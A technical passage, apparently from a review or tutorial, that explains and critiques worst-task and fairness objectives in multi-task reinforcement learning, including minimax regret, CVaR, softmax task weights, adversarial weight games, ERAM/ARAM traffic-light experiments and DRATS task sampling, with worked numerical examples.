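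| Training objective | Average return | Worst return | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin return | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |
| Average return | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |

Like the sticking drawer, the partner that always defects limits how well any agent can do. An agent can get at most 3 points against it, and only by defecting from the first round, before it knows which partner it has. The maximin agent therefore mostly defects and never learns what to do with a cooperative partner. Two copies of an agent that always defects get 3 points each, but they could get 12 each by cooperating. The difference of 9 matches the worst regret in the table.

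In a cooking game with neural-network agents, the maximin objective did better. With the training partners, it had a higher worst return (225 against 144) and a higher average return (267 against 232), but also a higher worst regret (266 against 231). With a separate set of partners from a public benchmark, even its worst regret was lower (118 against 187). These results come from three training runs per method, and regret was harder to measure here because Villin and colleagues had to train an approximate best policy for each partner. They also assume that no partner can make the agent's choices irrelevant, which removes the maximin objective's main disadvantage.

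Under minimax regret, unlike maximin, adding an option that nobody chooses can change the choice between two others. Suppose one policy has returns of 6 and 2 on two tasks, and another has 3 and 4. Their worst regrets are 2 and 3, so the first is better. If we add a third policy with returns of 0 and 7, the best return on task 2 rises to 7. The three policies' worst regrets become 5, 3 and 6, so the second policy is now best. Training a better specialist for one task can therefore change which of two unchanged generalists looks best.

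### The worst few tasks

A designer who can't identify the hopeless tasks can make the objective less sensitive to any single one, for example by averaging over the worst few. Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, apply conditional value at risk to tasks instead of runs:

CVaR_α = the mean of J_i over the tasks with J_i ≤ q_α,

where q_α is the level that a share α of tasks fall at or below. With 20 equally likely tasks and α = 0.1, it is the mean return on the worst two. Setting α = 1 gives the average, and as α goes to zero the measure approaches the minimum. They argue that the minimum may be meaningless when some bad cases are unavoidable, as when a patient will die under any treatment.

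When an agent is trained on its worst runs, changing the policy changes how likely each run is, which can bias the usual gradient estimates. Greenberg and colleagues prove that this source of bias disappears when the agent is trained on its worst tasks instead, because the policy doesn't affect how often each task comes up.

RoML trains the agent more on tasks with low returns. In 18 comparisons with two standard methods on simulated running and walking, it raised the mean return on the worst 5% of tasks every time, though by very different amounts. That mean rose from 1,072 to 1,259 for a running cheetah whose mass varied, but only from 1,140 to 1,141 in another case. The mean return over all tasks rose in 5 of the 18 comparisons.

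Mehta, Lee and Gray, in *Minimax Multi-Task Learning*, arrive at a similar compromise from the observation that a maximum is not robust to a few very hard tasks. In terms of losses, they minimise

b + (1/m) · Σ max(0, loss_i − b)

over both the model and the number b ≥ 0. For a whole number m, the best b makes this the mean of the m largest losses. With losses of 9, 4 and 1 and m = 2, the best value is 6.5, reached for example at b = 4. If the loss of 9 can't be reduced, the model can still improve its score by reducing the 4. A second hopeless task would take up the other place, however, and the remaining tasks would count for nothing. So m has to exceed the number of hopeless tasks, which the designer may not know.

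### Keeping the weights near uniform

One can write the largest return gap as a maximum over task weights q, which are non-negative and sum to one. The maximum of Σ q_i·g_i puts all the weight on the task with the largest gap. Corrado and colleagues point out that this makes training jump between tasks and gives no guarantee of progress on the others. An agent that stops practising a task also loses track of how well it does there. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from equal weights:

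maximise, over q, Σ q_i·g_i − (1/η) · KL(q‖u).

Here u gives each of the k tasks a weight of 1/k, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q_i·log(k·q_i), which is zero when the weights are equal and grows as they become uneven. The solution is a softmax:

q_i = exp(η·g_i) / Σ exp(η·g_j), with the sum over all tasks j.

For gaps of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the weights are:

| η | Gap 0.9 | Gap 0.5 | Gap 0.1 | Penalised maximum |
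|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.85 |

The row for η = 0 is the limit as η approaches 0. At η = 5, the exponentials are 90.0, 12.2 and 1.6, and dividing each by their sum, 103.8, gives the weights. The last column is (1/η)·log of the mean of exp(η·g_i) over the k tasks. As η grows, it rises from the average gap towards the largest, and it is never more than log(k)/η below the largest.

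The relative weight of two tasks depends only on the difference between their gaps. At η = 5, a task whose gap is 0.4 larger than another's gets e² ≈ 7.4 times as much weight. The effect of η therefore depends on the scale of the gaps. If the designer multiplied them all by 100, η = 5 would act like η = 500 on the original scale. Corrado and colleagues normalise the gaps partly for this reason.

The penalty softens the effect of a hopeless task only at first. If the gap of 0.9 is permanent and the agent closes the other two, the hopeless task's weight rises from 87% to 98%. A minimum weight for every task ensures that the others still get some practice, but most of the practice is still wasted on the hopeless one.

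### Sorted returns

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, instead attach fixed weights to ranks. They sort the returns from lowest to highest and compute the generalised Gini welfare

w₁·J₍₁₎ + w₂·J₍₂₎ + … + w_k·J₍k₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > w_k > 0.

The lowest return gets the largest weight, w₁, whichever task it comes from. The weighted sum approaches the average as the weights become equal, and the minimum as w₁ approaches 1. If each weight is vastly larger than the next, it gives leximin. Because every weight is positive, improving any task's return raises the score, so the arm with returns of 10 and 1 now beats the one with 1 and 1. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, they score 3.7 and 1.

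The function is concave because it is the lowest weighted total across all ways of assigning the weights to the tasks, so the problem stays convex in the occupancy measure. But intermediate weights don't always give an intermediate policy. If w₁ is below 2/3, the sprinkler always waters north. Above 2/3, it switches to the worst-task policy and waters north a third of the time.

Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, avoid choosing weights before training. They sort each policy's returns from lowest to highest and take running totals, so (8, 0) becomes (0, 8) and (5, 3) becomes (3, 8). One policy beats another if none of its totals is lower and at least one is higher, so (5, 3) beats (8, 0). Their method learns a set of unbeaten policies, and a person then chooses one. For the sprinkler,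 always watering north has totals of 0 and 4, and the worst-task policy has 1.33 and 2.67, so neither beats the other. Sorting also assumes that a return of 3 means the same on every task, so the designer has to choose comparable units first.

### A cap on disparity

Ramesh and colleagues start from the average and limit how far apart the tasks may be:

maximise the mean of J_i, subject to |J_i − J_j| ≤ ε for every pair of tasks.

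A large ε gives the average objective. For the sprinkler, an ε between 0 and 4 gives p = (2 + ε)/6, so as ε increases, the policy moves smoothly from watering north a third of the time to always watering north.

Taken literally, the cap is harmful when one task is hopeless. If the arm can't get more than 1 on the drawer, then with ε = 0 it may not get more than 1 on the parcels either, so it would have to sort them badly on purpose.

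The objective that Ramesh and colleagues go on to use doesn't have this fault. It minimises over task weights z, with a charge for uneven ones:

maximise, over policies, the minimum over z of Σ z_i·J_i + (ε/2) · Σ |z_i − 1/k|.

Moving weight from one task to the worst task lowers the first sum in proportion to the difference between their returns, and costs ε per unit of weight moved. The minimum therefore moves weight away from exactly those tasks that are more than ε above the worst. Working this through gives a simpler form of the objective, the mean over tasks of

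min(J_i, J_worst + ε).

Each task earns credit only for returns up to ε above the worst task's return. The arm is no longer penalized for sorting well, but its return on the drawer task still limits the credit it can gain. With ε = 2, sorting earns credit only up to a return of 3. To reward sorting up to a return of 10, the designer has to set ε to at least 9 or score the drawer task on a different scale.

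## How is the best worst-case policy computed?

A learning agent usually knows too little about its environment to solve the worst-task linear program directly. The usual alternative is to turn the problem into a game between the agent and an adversary. In each round, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, for which good algorithms already exist.

### An adversary that picks task weights

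One can write the lowest return, like the largest return gap, in terms of task weights:

min over k of J_k = min over w of Σ w_k·J_k,

where the weights w are non-negative and sum to one. A weighted sum of returns is itself the return on a single combined reward, r_w(s,a) = Σ w_k·r_k(s,a). The worst-task problem is therefore a game in which the agent picks an occupancy measure λ, the adversary sees it and picks w, and the agent gets ⟨λ, r_w⟩.

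If the adversary has to move first, the agent can do at least as well, because it sees the weights before it acts. It turns out that the order makes no difference:

max over λ of min over w of ⟨λ, r_w⟩ = min over w of max over λ of ⟨λ, r_w⟩.

One can derive this from the linear program, which maximises t subject to ⟨λ, r_k⟩ ≥ t for every task and the balance equation for every state. Give each task constraint a multiplier w_k ≥ 0 and each balance equation a multiplier v(s), and add them to the objective. For any λ and t that satisfy the constraints, the sum is at least t. Collecting terms, it equals

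t·(1 − Σ w_k) + Σ ξ(s)·v(s) + Σ λ(s,a)·[r_w(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)·v(s′) − v(s)].

The first term vanishes if the weights sum to one. The last term is at most zero if v(s) is at least r_w(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)·v(s′) for every state and action. That leaves Σ ξ(s)·v(s) as an upper bound on the worst return of any policy. The smallest v that satisfies these inequalities is the best achievable return from each state under the reward r_w, so the bound for this v is the best return on the combined reward. By linear programming duality, the lowest bound over all weights equals the highest worst return.

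Byeon and colleagues point out that the standard minimax theorem doesn't apply directly to policies, because returns are not concave in the action probabilities. Reformulating the problem in terms of occupancy measures avoids this difficulty.

For the sprinkler, let w be the weight on the north task. Always watering north has a weighted return of 4w, always watering south has 2(1 − w), and splitting has 1. The adversary chooses w to minimize the largest of these, which gives w = 1/3 and a weighted return of 4/3. This equals the best worst-task return. Average-reward training is equivalent to fixing w at 1/2, where the largest weighted return is 2.

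For any task weights, the best weighted return is an upper bound on the best worst-task return, and any policy's own worst-task return is a lower bound. With w = 0.4, the best weighted return is 1.6, and a sprinkler that waters north 40% of the time has a worst-task return of 1.2, so the best worst-task return lies between 1.2 and 1.6. Byeon and colleagues use the difference between the two bounds, called the Nash gap, to measure how far a policy and a set of weights are from a solution. The upper bound is valid only if the agent finds the best policy for the weights, and with a neural network there is usually no way to check that.

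### The right weights can give the wrong policy

At weights of 1/3 and 2/3, always watering north, always watering south and any random choice between the two tie for the highest weighted return. The weights therefore rule out splitting but don't determine how often to water each field. A standard algorithm trained on the weighted reward may learn either pure policy, and each has a worst return of 0.

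Park and colleagues call this indeterminacy. It arises because the best weighted return, as a function of w, has a kink at the solution. The best policy is to water north when w is just above 1/3 and south when w is just below it. The policy we want is a mixture of the two, and no choice of weights makes it the only best response.

### Averaging the rounds

One solution is to play the game repeatedly and average the agent's policies. The adversary starts with equal weights on the tasks. In each round, the agent plays the best policy for the current weights, then the adversary multiplies each task's weight by, for example, exp(−0.1·J_k) and rescales the weights to sum to one. This update is called the multiplicative weights method.

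| Round | Weight on north | The agent waters | North's share so far | Worst return of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | north | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | north | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.31 | south | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.35 | north | 3/4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.27 | south | 3/5 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.31 | south | 1/2 | 1.00 |

From round 4 on, the agent repeats the cycle north, south, south. Its latest policy always has a worst return of 0, but its average policy approaches watering north a third of the time. After 300 rounds, the average policy has returns of 1.35 and 1.33.

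In every round, the agent plays the best policy for that round's weights, so its payoff is at least the value of the game. Suppose the agent earns an average of δ more per round than it would have under the adversary's best fixed weights, chosen in hindsight. Those fixed weights would have put everything on the task with the lowest average return, so that return is at least the value of the game minus δ. If the agent's responses also fall short of the best by ε on average, the bound becomes the value minus δ minus ε. (Researchers call δ and ε regrets, but they are different from regret on a task.) With multiplicative weights and a suitable step size, δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√K over K rounds.

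Zahavy and colleagues show that the same idea works for any convex function of the occupancy measure. A convex function is the highest of the straight lines or planes that touch its graph from below. The adversary picks one of these planes, and the agent's reward for the round is the negative of that plane's slope. For the worst-task objective, picking a plane means picking task weights. If the objective is instead to imitate an expert, the agent gets more reward in states it has so far visited less often than the expert did. They also find that many existing methods for imitation, exploration and constrained problems are versions of this game that differ mainly in how each player updates its choice.

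Solving a whole reinforcement-learning problem in each round may be wasteful, because the reward is about to change. Zahavy and colleagues compare this approach with making a single update to the policy in each round. Their bounds on the experience needed to reach an error of ε grow like 1/ε³ when the agent nearly solves each round's problem and like 1/ε² when it makes single updates. Both bounds assume that the adversary knows exactly how the agent spends its time, but in practice it would have to estimate this from samples too.

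The drawback of averaging is having to store policies from many rounds or train a new one to match the average, because the result is not simply the last policy trained.

### Adding entropy

The other solution is to reward the agent for randomising. The entropy of a set of action probabilities is −Σ π(a|s)·log π(a|s), which is zero for a certain choice and largest when all actions are equally likely. Park and colleagues add τ times the policy's entropy to every task's reward, for some small τ > 0. For any weights there is now exactly one best policy:

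π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/τ).

Here Q(s,a) is the best achievable return, entropy bonuses included, after taking action a in state s, and v(s) = τ·log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ) is a smooth version of the maximum over actions. The kink disappears, and the right weights now determine the policy. For the sprinkler, the solutions are:

| τ | Weight on north | Waters north | Waters south | Splits | Worst return |
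|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.332 | 33% | 67% | 0% | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.322 | 33% | 65% | 2% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.276 | 26% | 52% | 21% | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0.218 | 24% | 48% | 27% | 1.24 |

A larger τ leads to more splitting, which wastes water, but a very small τ makes the policy highly sensitive to the weights. Suppose someone solves the problem without entropy, gets a weight of exactly 1/3, and then adds a little entropy. North and south have equal weighted returns, so the sprinkler waters each half the time, and the worst return is 1. With τ = 0.01, changing the weight by about 0.001 can raise the worst return to 1.33. The weights therefore have to be optimized with entropy included. This sensitivity doesn't appear in Park and colleagues' example because its payoffs are symmetric, so equal weights are optimal with or without entropy.

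### Zhang and colleagues: prices on states

Zhang and colleagues published a learning algorithm for their caution problem, maximise ⟨λ, r⟩ − c·ρ(λ), in 2020. It covers any convex risk ρ, including peak risk. Instead of searching over policies, it adjusts λ directly and treats v(s), the multiplier on each state's balance equation, as a price for spending time in that state. Each step of the algorithm goes as follows:

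1. Draw a state and action (s,a), usually in proportion to the current λ and occasionally uniformly at random. Draw a start state too. A simulator then supplies a reward r̂ and a next state s′.
2. Raise the price v(s), and lower the prices of s′ and the start state. If λ claims more time in a state than arrivals can account for, the price of that state goes up.
3. Increase λ(s,a) if r̂ + γ·v(s′) − v(s) is high relative to other pairs, and reduce it if it is low. Adjust every entry of λ to reduce the risk as well.
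4. Rescale λ so that its entries again sum to 1/(1 − γ).

After T steps, the output is the average of all the λs.

Step 3 needs the slope of the risk, but a maximum has no unique slope where two of its functions tie. It is enough to use a subgradient, which is the slope of any plane that touches the graph and never rises above it. For ρ(λ) = max over j of f_j(λ), the slope of whichever f_j is largest at the current λ is a subgradient, and at a tie any of the tied functions can be used. In the worst-task problem, this slope is −r_j for the worst task j, so the algorithm in effect adds c times that task's reward to the ordinary reward. If the risk is exposure to danger regions, the algorithm subtracts c·(1 − γ) from the ordinary reward in every state of the most-visited region.

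This adversary puts all its weight on one task at a time, and the averaging at the end mixes the tasks. Early in training, the algorithm may also pick the wrong task, because it estimates the return on task j as ⟨λ, r_j⟩, which may be a return no policy could achieve until λ satisfies the balance equations.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected error is at most ε if the number of sampled steps is on the order of

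T = |S||A| · log(|S||A|) · (1 + 2cσ)² / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²).

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, c is the price on risk, and γ is the discount factor. σ is the largest entry, ignoring signs, that a subgradient of the risk can have. In the worst-task problem this is the largest reward, so it is at most 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The number of tasks doesn't appear in the bound, although a longer list of tasks makes each step slower, because the algorithm has to find the worst one.

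The bound's dependence on |S||A| is close to the best possible for ordinary reinforcement learning, but its other factors can be very large. For a 10-by-10 grid with four actions, γ = 0.9, cσ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 22 billion samples, not counting a constant factor that the paper doesn't specify. Raising γ to 0.99 multiplies that number by 10,000. The bound covers the least favourable environment, so a typical environment may need far fewer samples.

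The averaged λ satisfies the balance equations only approximately, with a total imbalance of at most (1 − γ)ε/(1 + cσ). If we derive a policy from this λ in the usual way, the policy's true occupancy measure differs from λ by at most ε/(1 + cσ) in total. When the ordinary reward is between 0 and 1, this difference changes the objective by at most another ε.

The paper tests two risks on a 10-by-10 grid with four moves, but neither is peak risk. The first is the variance of the reward. The agent trained to avoid variance took a route with fewer penalties, and over 100 simulated runs its mean return was similar to the ordinary agent's, with less variance. Variance isn't convex, so this test needed an extended algorithm with a weaker guarantee. The second risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an earlier policy's behaviour. That policy had learned to avoid an area with a reward of −5.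 When the researchers raised the reward there to 0, the new agent still avoided the area. The general approach can therefore work on a small problem, but these tests provide little evidence of how well it handles the kinks in a maximum.

The algorithm also requires a table with an entry for every state and action, and a simulator that can start from any state. Most later work on the worst-task objective drops both requirements.

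### Park and colleagues: descending over the weights

Park and colleagues instead minimise over the task weights w. They define L(w) as the best return any policy can achieve on the combined reward, with entropy included. Each policy's weighted return is linear in w, so L is a maximum of linear functions plus entropy terms and is therefore convex. The entropy also makes L smooth, so gradient descent on the weights can minimise it.

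The difficulty is finding which way is downhill. Their method keeps one main neural network, which estimates Q for the current weights, and proceeds as follows:

1. Collect experience with the main network's policy and store it.
2. Make about 20 copies of the network, and give each copy slightly different task weights.
3. Update each copy once on the stored experience, using its own weights.
4. Estimate L for each copy, and fit a linear function of the weights to the results.
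5. Discard the copies, and move the main weights a small step against the fitted slope. If the new weights are negative or don't sum to one, replace them with the nearest valid weights.
6. Update the main network with the new weights and repeat.

Park and colleagues prove that, as the number of copies grows, the fitted slope approaches the slope of a slightly smoothed version of L. The proof assumes exact values of L, but a copy that has had one update gives only a rough estimate. They argue that the estimate is good enough because the copies' weights are very close to the original weights.

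In Park and colleagues' traffic-light simulation, where more cars arrived from the north and south, this method's worst return was −1,455, better than the −2,397 from average-reward training. The weights settled at 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. When they held the weights equal and changed nothing else, the gap between the busy and quiet roads widened again, so the improvement seems to come from the weights. Using fewer copies also lowered the worst return.

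The agent can find the slope more simply, without any copies. When w_k rises by a small amount, L changes by about J_k times that amount, where J_k is the return on task k of the best policy for the current weights. The best policy changes too, but this has no first-order effect because the current policy was already the best one. So the slope is the list of these returns, which the agent can estimate from its own runs.

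### ERAM and ARAM: updating both players at once

Byeon and colleagues, an overlapping group, use this slope in their October 2025 paper. Their algorithm ERAM updates the policy once on the combined reward and then updates the weights by a formula:

new w_k ∝ w_k^β · exp(−(1 − β)·J_k/τ_w).

Here ∝ means that one rescales the results to sum to one. β lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much the old weights count. τ_w > 0 determines how evenly the adversary spreads its weight, as τ does for the agent's actions. For example, with two equally weighted tasks, returns of 2 and 1, β = 0.5 and τ_w = 1, the new weights are 0.38 and 0.62. If the returns stayed the same, repeated updates would bring the weights to 0.27 and 0.73, in proportion to exp(−J_k/τ_w). Corrado and colleagues' softmax weights have the same form, with return gaps in place of low returns.

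With β = 0 and τ_w close to zero, all the weight goes to whichever task is currently worst. Byeon and colleagues note that the earlier method GGF-PPO does this, and that only its average policy is guaranteed to converge. Spreading the weight across tasks and changing it gradually are meant to stop the cycling we saw with the sprinkler, so that the last policy is good.

The drawback of this spreading is that the adversary no longer focuses fully on the worst task. If the sprinkler's own entropy bonus is negligible, its two returns differ by τ_w·log 2. They are 1.38 and 1.31 with τ_w = 0.1, and 1.80 and 1.10 with τ_w = 1. When τ_w is above about 5.8, the sprinkler waters only the north field, as it would under average-reward training.

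Byeon and colleagues prove that ERAM's last policy converges, at a rate that shrinks the error by a constant factor per step. The proof is for a policy stored as a table, with the policy learning faster than the weights. If the estimates of the returns have errors, the policy converges only to within a distance that depends on those errors. The theorem also requires

τ_w ≥ 12K(r_max + τ·log|A|)² / (τ(1 − γ)⁴),

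where K is the number of tasks and r_max is the largest reward, ignoring signs. This condition is so strong that it defeats the purpose. Two tasks' returns can differ by at most 2r_max/(1 − γ), and the final weights are proportional to exp(−J_k/τ_w). Combining these facts with the condition shows that the weights of any two tasks end up within about 3% of each other, whatever the environment. With γ = 0.95 the difference is a few parts in a million. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence only when the agent is maximising something very close to the average.

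In practice, ERAM seems to converge under much weaker conditions. Byeon and colleagues tested it on 150 small random environments with τ_w = 0.05, and the Nash gap still fell quickly, although the theorem would have required a value in the billions. In three random environments with two states each, ERAM's value approached the optimum while Park and colleagues' method kept oscillating. Byeon and colleagues also note that an existing proof for two-player games would carry over to the worst-task problem if both players used matching step sizes and regularisation, which ERAM's players don't. So the proof may require a stronger condition than the method needs.

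The paper's second algorithm, ARAM, pulls the task weights towards a set of reference weights that favor tasks resembling the worst one, instead of towards equal weights. To compute the reference weights, it multiplies each task's reward by the worst task's reward at the same moment, averages the products, and applies a softmax. The paper doesn't prove that ARAM converges.

This rule makes sense for waiting times, which are treated as negative rewards. Two roads with long queues at the same time have a large positive product, so both get weight. With positive rewards, the rule can favor the better task instead. If the worst task always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 4, their products with the worst task's reward are 1 and 4, and 95% of the reference weight goes to the better task. Subtracting 5 from both rewards gives −4 and −1, with products of 16 and 4, and nearly all the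 reference weight goes to the worst task. ARAM's final weights also depend on the actual returns, which may correct for this, but a designer should check the sign of the rewards before using the rule.

### The traffic-light experiment

Byeon and colleagues' main experiment simulates a junction of four roads, each with four lanes. The agent sees the state of the traffic and chooses which lights are green. The first test, Base-4, has one return per road, and most of its traffic runs north–south, evenly in both directions. Asym-4 has heavy traffic from two of the four directions and turning rates that differ by road. Asym-16 has the same traffic as Asym-4 but one return per lane. Training lasts 100,000 steps in the first two tests and 200,000 in the third.

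The two new algorithms use PPO to update the policy. The comparison methods are Park and colleagues' algorithm, GGF-PPO, GGF-DQN (which aims at the expected minimum) and Avg-DQN, a standard deep Q-learning agent trained on the average reward. The table shows the worst return, averaged over five training runs with 32 test episodes each:

| Method | Base-4 | Asym-4 | Asym-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARAM | −1,160 | −2,696 | −15,043 |
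| ERAM | −1,387 | −2,732 | −17,334 |
| Park and colleagues | −1,681 | −3,510 | −23,663 |
| GGF-PPO | −1,731 | −3,501 | −21,663 |
| GGF-DQN | −1,838 | −3,053 | −17,792 |
| Avg-DQN | −2,774 | −4,245 | −27,499 |

Every method designed to protect the worst road or lane did better than average-reward training, and ARAM did best in all three tests. In Base-4, its worst return was 58% closer to zero than Avg-DQN's. The tests included no PPO agent trained on the average reward, so some of that difference may come from using PPO instead of Q-learning. GGF-PPO is a fairer comparison for ERAM, because the two differ mainly in how they set the weights. ERAM's worst return was closer to zero than GGF-PPO's by 20% in Base-4, 22% in Asym-4 and 20% in Asym-16.

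Park and colleagues' method may have done poorly in Asym-16 because it used only 20 copies. Fitting a linear function of 16 weights means estimating 17 numbers, and 20 noisy results are barely enough for that.

The size of the advantage depends partly on how one combines the five training runs. The table gives the average of each run's worst return. Park and colleagues instead averaged each road's return over the runs and then took the lowest average, which can hide poor returns if different runs neglect different roads. Scored that way, their method gets −1,455 in Base-4, and ARAM gets −1,140. In Asym-4, ERAM's lead over GGF-DQN shrinks from 321 to 102. Byeon and colleagues' scoring is better, because someone who deploys the system will use one trained policy and not an average of five. But they don't report how much the worst returns varied between runs, and they chose the settings for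 ERAM and ARAM separately for each test, from 63 combinations of β and the weights' step size alone. Small differences in the table may therefore not mean much.

The savings in time and memory are clearer. In Base-4, training took 111 minutes with ERAM, 120 with ARAM, 122 with GGF-PPO and 346 with Park and colleagues' method. In Asym-16, it took 356, 365, 394 and 1,125 minutes, respectively. For each update of the weights in Base-4, ERAM and ARAM needed 13,704 network parameters, while Park and colleagues' method needed 274,084, 20 times as many, because of the copies. Both numbers are trivial for a modern computer, but a 20-fold increase would be prohibitive for a large language model.

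## Does worst-task training work with neural networks?

A neural network that learns several tasks at once usually learns some much faster than others. Training can help the slow ones by giving them more weight in the objective or by collecting more data on them. Both methods change the expected gradient in the same way, but they can give very different results in experiments.

### Practising the weakest tasks more often

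Corrado and colleagues collect more practice. Their method, DRATS (Distributionally Robust Adaptive Task Sampling), starts from the softened largest return gap and uses the task weights q as probabilities for choosing what to practise next. The weights start out equal, and training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a task according to q, record one run of it, and continue until the batch is full.
2. Estimate the return on each task from its runs in the batch.
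3. Compute each task's normalised gap, g_i = (target − return)/(target − return of a random policy).
4. Update the weights: new q_i ∝ q_i^(1 − α/η) · exp(α·g_i). Here η sets how strongly the weights favour large gaps, and α sets how fast they move.
5. Raise any weight that is below a minimum to that minimum, and scale down the others.
6. Update the network on the batch with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO, and discard the batch.

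DRATS uses the same kind of weight update as ERAM does in the traffic-light experiments, but it uses the weights to choose tasks rather than to combine rewards.

Suppose three tasks have gaps of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, with η = 4 and α = 2. If the weights start equal, the first update changes them to 60.6%, 27.2% and 12.2%. If the gaps don't change, the second update changes them to 71.8%, 21.6% and 6.5%. The larger experiments use a minimum weight of 1/(4k) for k tasks. With three tasks, step 5 would therefore raise the last weight from 6.5% to 8.3%.

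The minimum keeps the network from forgetting solved tasks and keeps the estimates in step 2 usable. If a small batch contains no runs of a solved task, the task's estimated return defaults to zero. The gap then looks large, and the weights shift back to a task that needs no practice. In a small test with few runs per batch, DRATS learned fastest with the smallest α that Corrado and colleagues tried.

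### Results in simulated robotics

Corrado and colleagues tested DRATS on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Training runs per method | Learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 4 routes of increasing length | 50 | REINFORCE |
| MuJoCo6 | 6 simulated bodies learning to move | 20 | PPO |
| MetaWorld-MT10 | 10 robot-arm tasks | 20 | PPO |
| MetaWorld-MT50 | 50 robot-arm tasks | 10 | PPO |

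REINFORCE is an older and simpler policy-gradient algorithm than PPO. The main comparison methods differ only in how they choose tasks. Uniform sampling chooses every task with equal probability. "Learning progress" favours tasks whose return has changed most since the last update, and "learning potential" favours those where the network's predictions of future reward are least accurate. "Hard first" samples evenly from a few unsolved tasks with the lowest returns, and replaces a task once its return passes a set threshold.

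DRATS had the highest average return on MuJoCo6, MT10 and MT50, mainly because it did better on the hardest tasks. On MuJoCo6, all the methods did about equally well on four of the six tasks. The other two were Ant, a four-legged body, and Humanoid:

| Method | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| DRATS | solved | solved |
| Hard first | no progress | solved |
| Learning potential | no progress | solved |
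| Uniform | no progress | learned more slowly |
| Learning progress | no progress | learned more slowly than with uniform sampling |

DRATS spent 40–70% of its practice on Ant for the first 50 million steps. The paper reports about 30% for all the other methods, but that can't be right for uniform sampling, which gives each of the six tasks 17%. The method that follows learning progress gave Humanoid too little practice, because a task that the network has barely begun to learn has a flat learning curve, just like one it has finished learning.

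On MT10, most of the difference came from three tasks: picking up and placing an object, pushing one, and inserting a peg. After 6 million steps, DRATS had higher returns on these tasks than uniform sampling had at the end of training. On MT50, DRATS did much better than the other methods on hard tasks such as disassembling an object, which it trained on two to three times as often as they did.

Hard first also concentrates on tasks with low returns, but it did badly on several hard tasks in both MetaWorld benchmarks. When a task passed its threshold, the method abruptly stopped training on it, the network forgot it, and the cycle repeated. Poorly chosen thresholds don't explain this, since Corrado and colleagues chose them from DRATS's learning curves to give hard first its best chance. But hard first's inventors designed it for algorithms that reuse old data, and PPO discards each batch,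 so this test may understate how well the original works.

The settings of the other comparison methods are less clear. For learning progress on MT10, η is 12 in the text but 8 in the settings table.

### More weight or more data?

DRATS raised the average return as well as the returns on the hardest tasks. If the tasks had been competing for the network's capacity, we would expect gains on the hard ones to lower returns on others. The result fits Corrado and colleagues' view that uniform sampling wastes practice on easy tasks.

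To test this, Corrado and colleagues ran a version of DRATS on Gridworld that sampled the tasks evenly and multiplied each task's contribution to the objective by its weight. This version learned much more slowly than DRATS and also more slowly than plain uniform training. It kept collecting data on solved tasks, and because it gave the easy tasks little weight, it was slower to learn from them what would have helped with the hard ones.

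Reweighting gives a noisier gradient because the most important task has no more data than the others. Suppose runs on all k tasks are equally noisy. If we ignore the randomness in drawing the tasks, the variance of the gradient is k·Σ q_i² times as large with reweighting as with sampling by q. With six tasks, 70% of the weight on one and 6% on each of the others, it is about three times as large. Hard tasks may also need more data for an equally accurate gradient. On the four Gridworld tasks, the amounts needed were in the ratio 1 : 1.5 : 2 : 4, so the hardest task needed 47% of the data, while an even split gives it 25%.

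The paper says that DRATS leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but this is true only of each task's own gradient. The network follows the sum, in which a task that supplies 70% of the runs has 70% of the weight. DRATS therefore changes both the data and the objective, and the experiments leave out one of the four combinations:

| Practice | Weights in the objective | Result on Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
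| Equal | Equal | Slower than DRATS |
| Equal | By gap | Slowest of the three |
| By gap | By gap (DRATS) | Fastest |
| By gap | Equal | Not tested |

One could test the last combination by sampling tasks as DRATS does and dividing each run's contribution by k·q_i. If this did as well as DRATS, the benefit would come entirely from the data. Without that test, we can't tell whether the network learned Ant because it had more runs to learn from or because Ant counted for more in each update.

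Other evidence suggests that the benefit doesn't come from strict attention to the worst task. On Gridworld, values of η from 2 to 16 gave nearly identical results, and larger values, which come closer to the pure worst-task objective, slowed learning. On MT50, η was only 3. If the network had solved 49 of the tasks and had a gap of 1 on the other, the unsolved task would get 29% of the practice. The softened objective would be 0.11, compared with a largest gap of 1 and an average gap of 0.02. The MT50 results therefore support an objective much closer to the average gap than to the largest gap.

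### The convergence theorem

Corrado and colleagues prove that after enough rounds of training,

max over i of (1/T)·Σ g_i(θ_t) ≤ min over θ of max over i of g_i(θ) + ε.

θ_t is the network in round t, and the sum runs over the T rounds. The proof treats training as a game between the network and the task weights, like the ones that average the agent's policies over rounds. It bounds how much the weights lose by adjusting gradually, adds log(k)/η for the softening, and assumes a bound for the network.

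The last part is a strong assumption. For any sequence of task weights, the network's total weighted gap must exceed that of the best fixed network by at most C√T, for some constant C. The paper says that online gradient descent satisfies this condition. That is true for convex losses, but a neural network's loss isn't convex. For example, the "go" and "take" agent never improves if it starts with a probability of zero for both actions, so the excess grows in proportion to T. In effect, the theorem proves that the task weighting works if training the network works.

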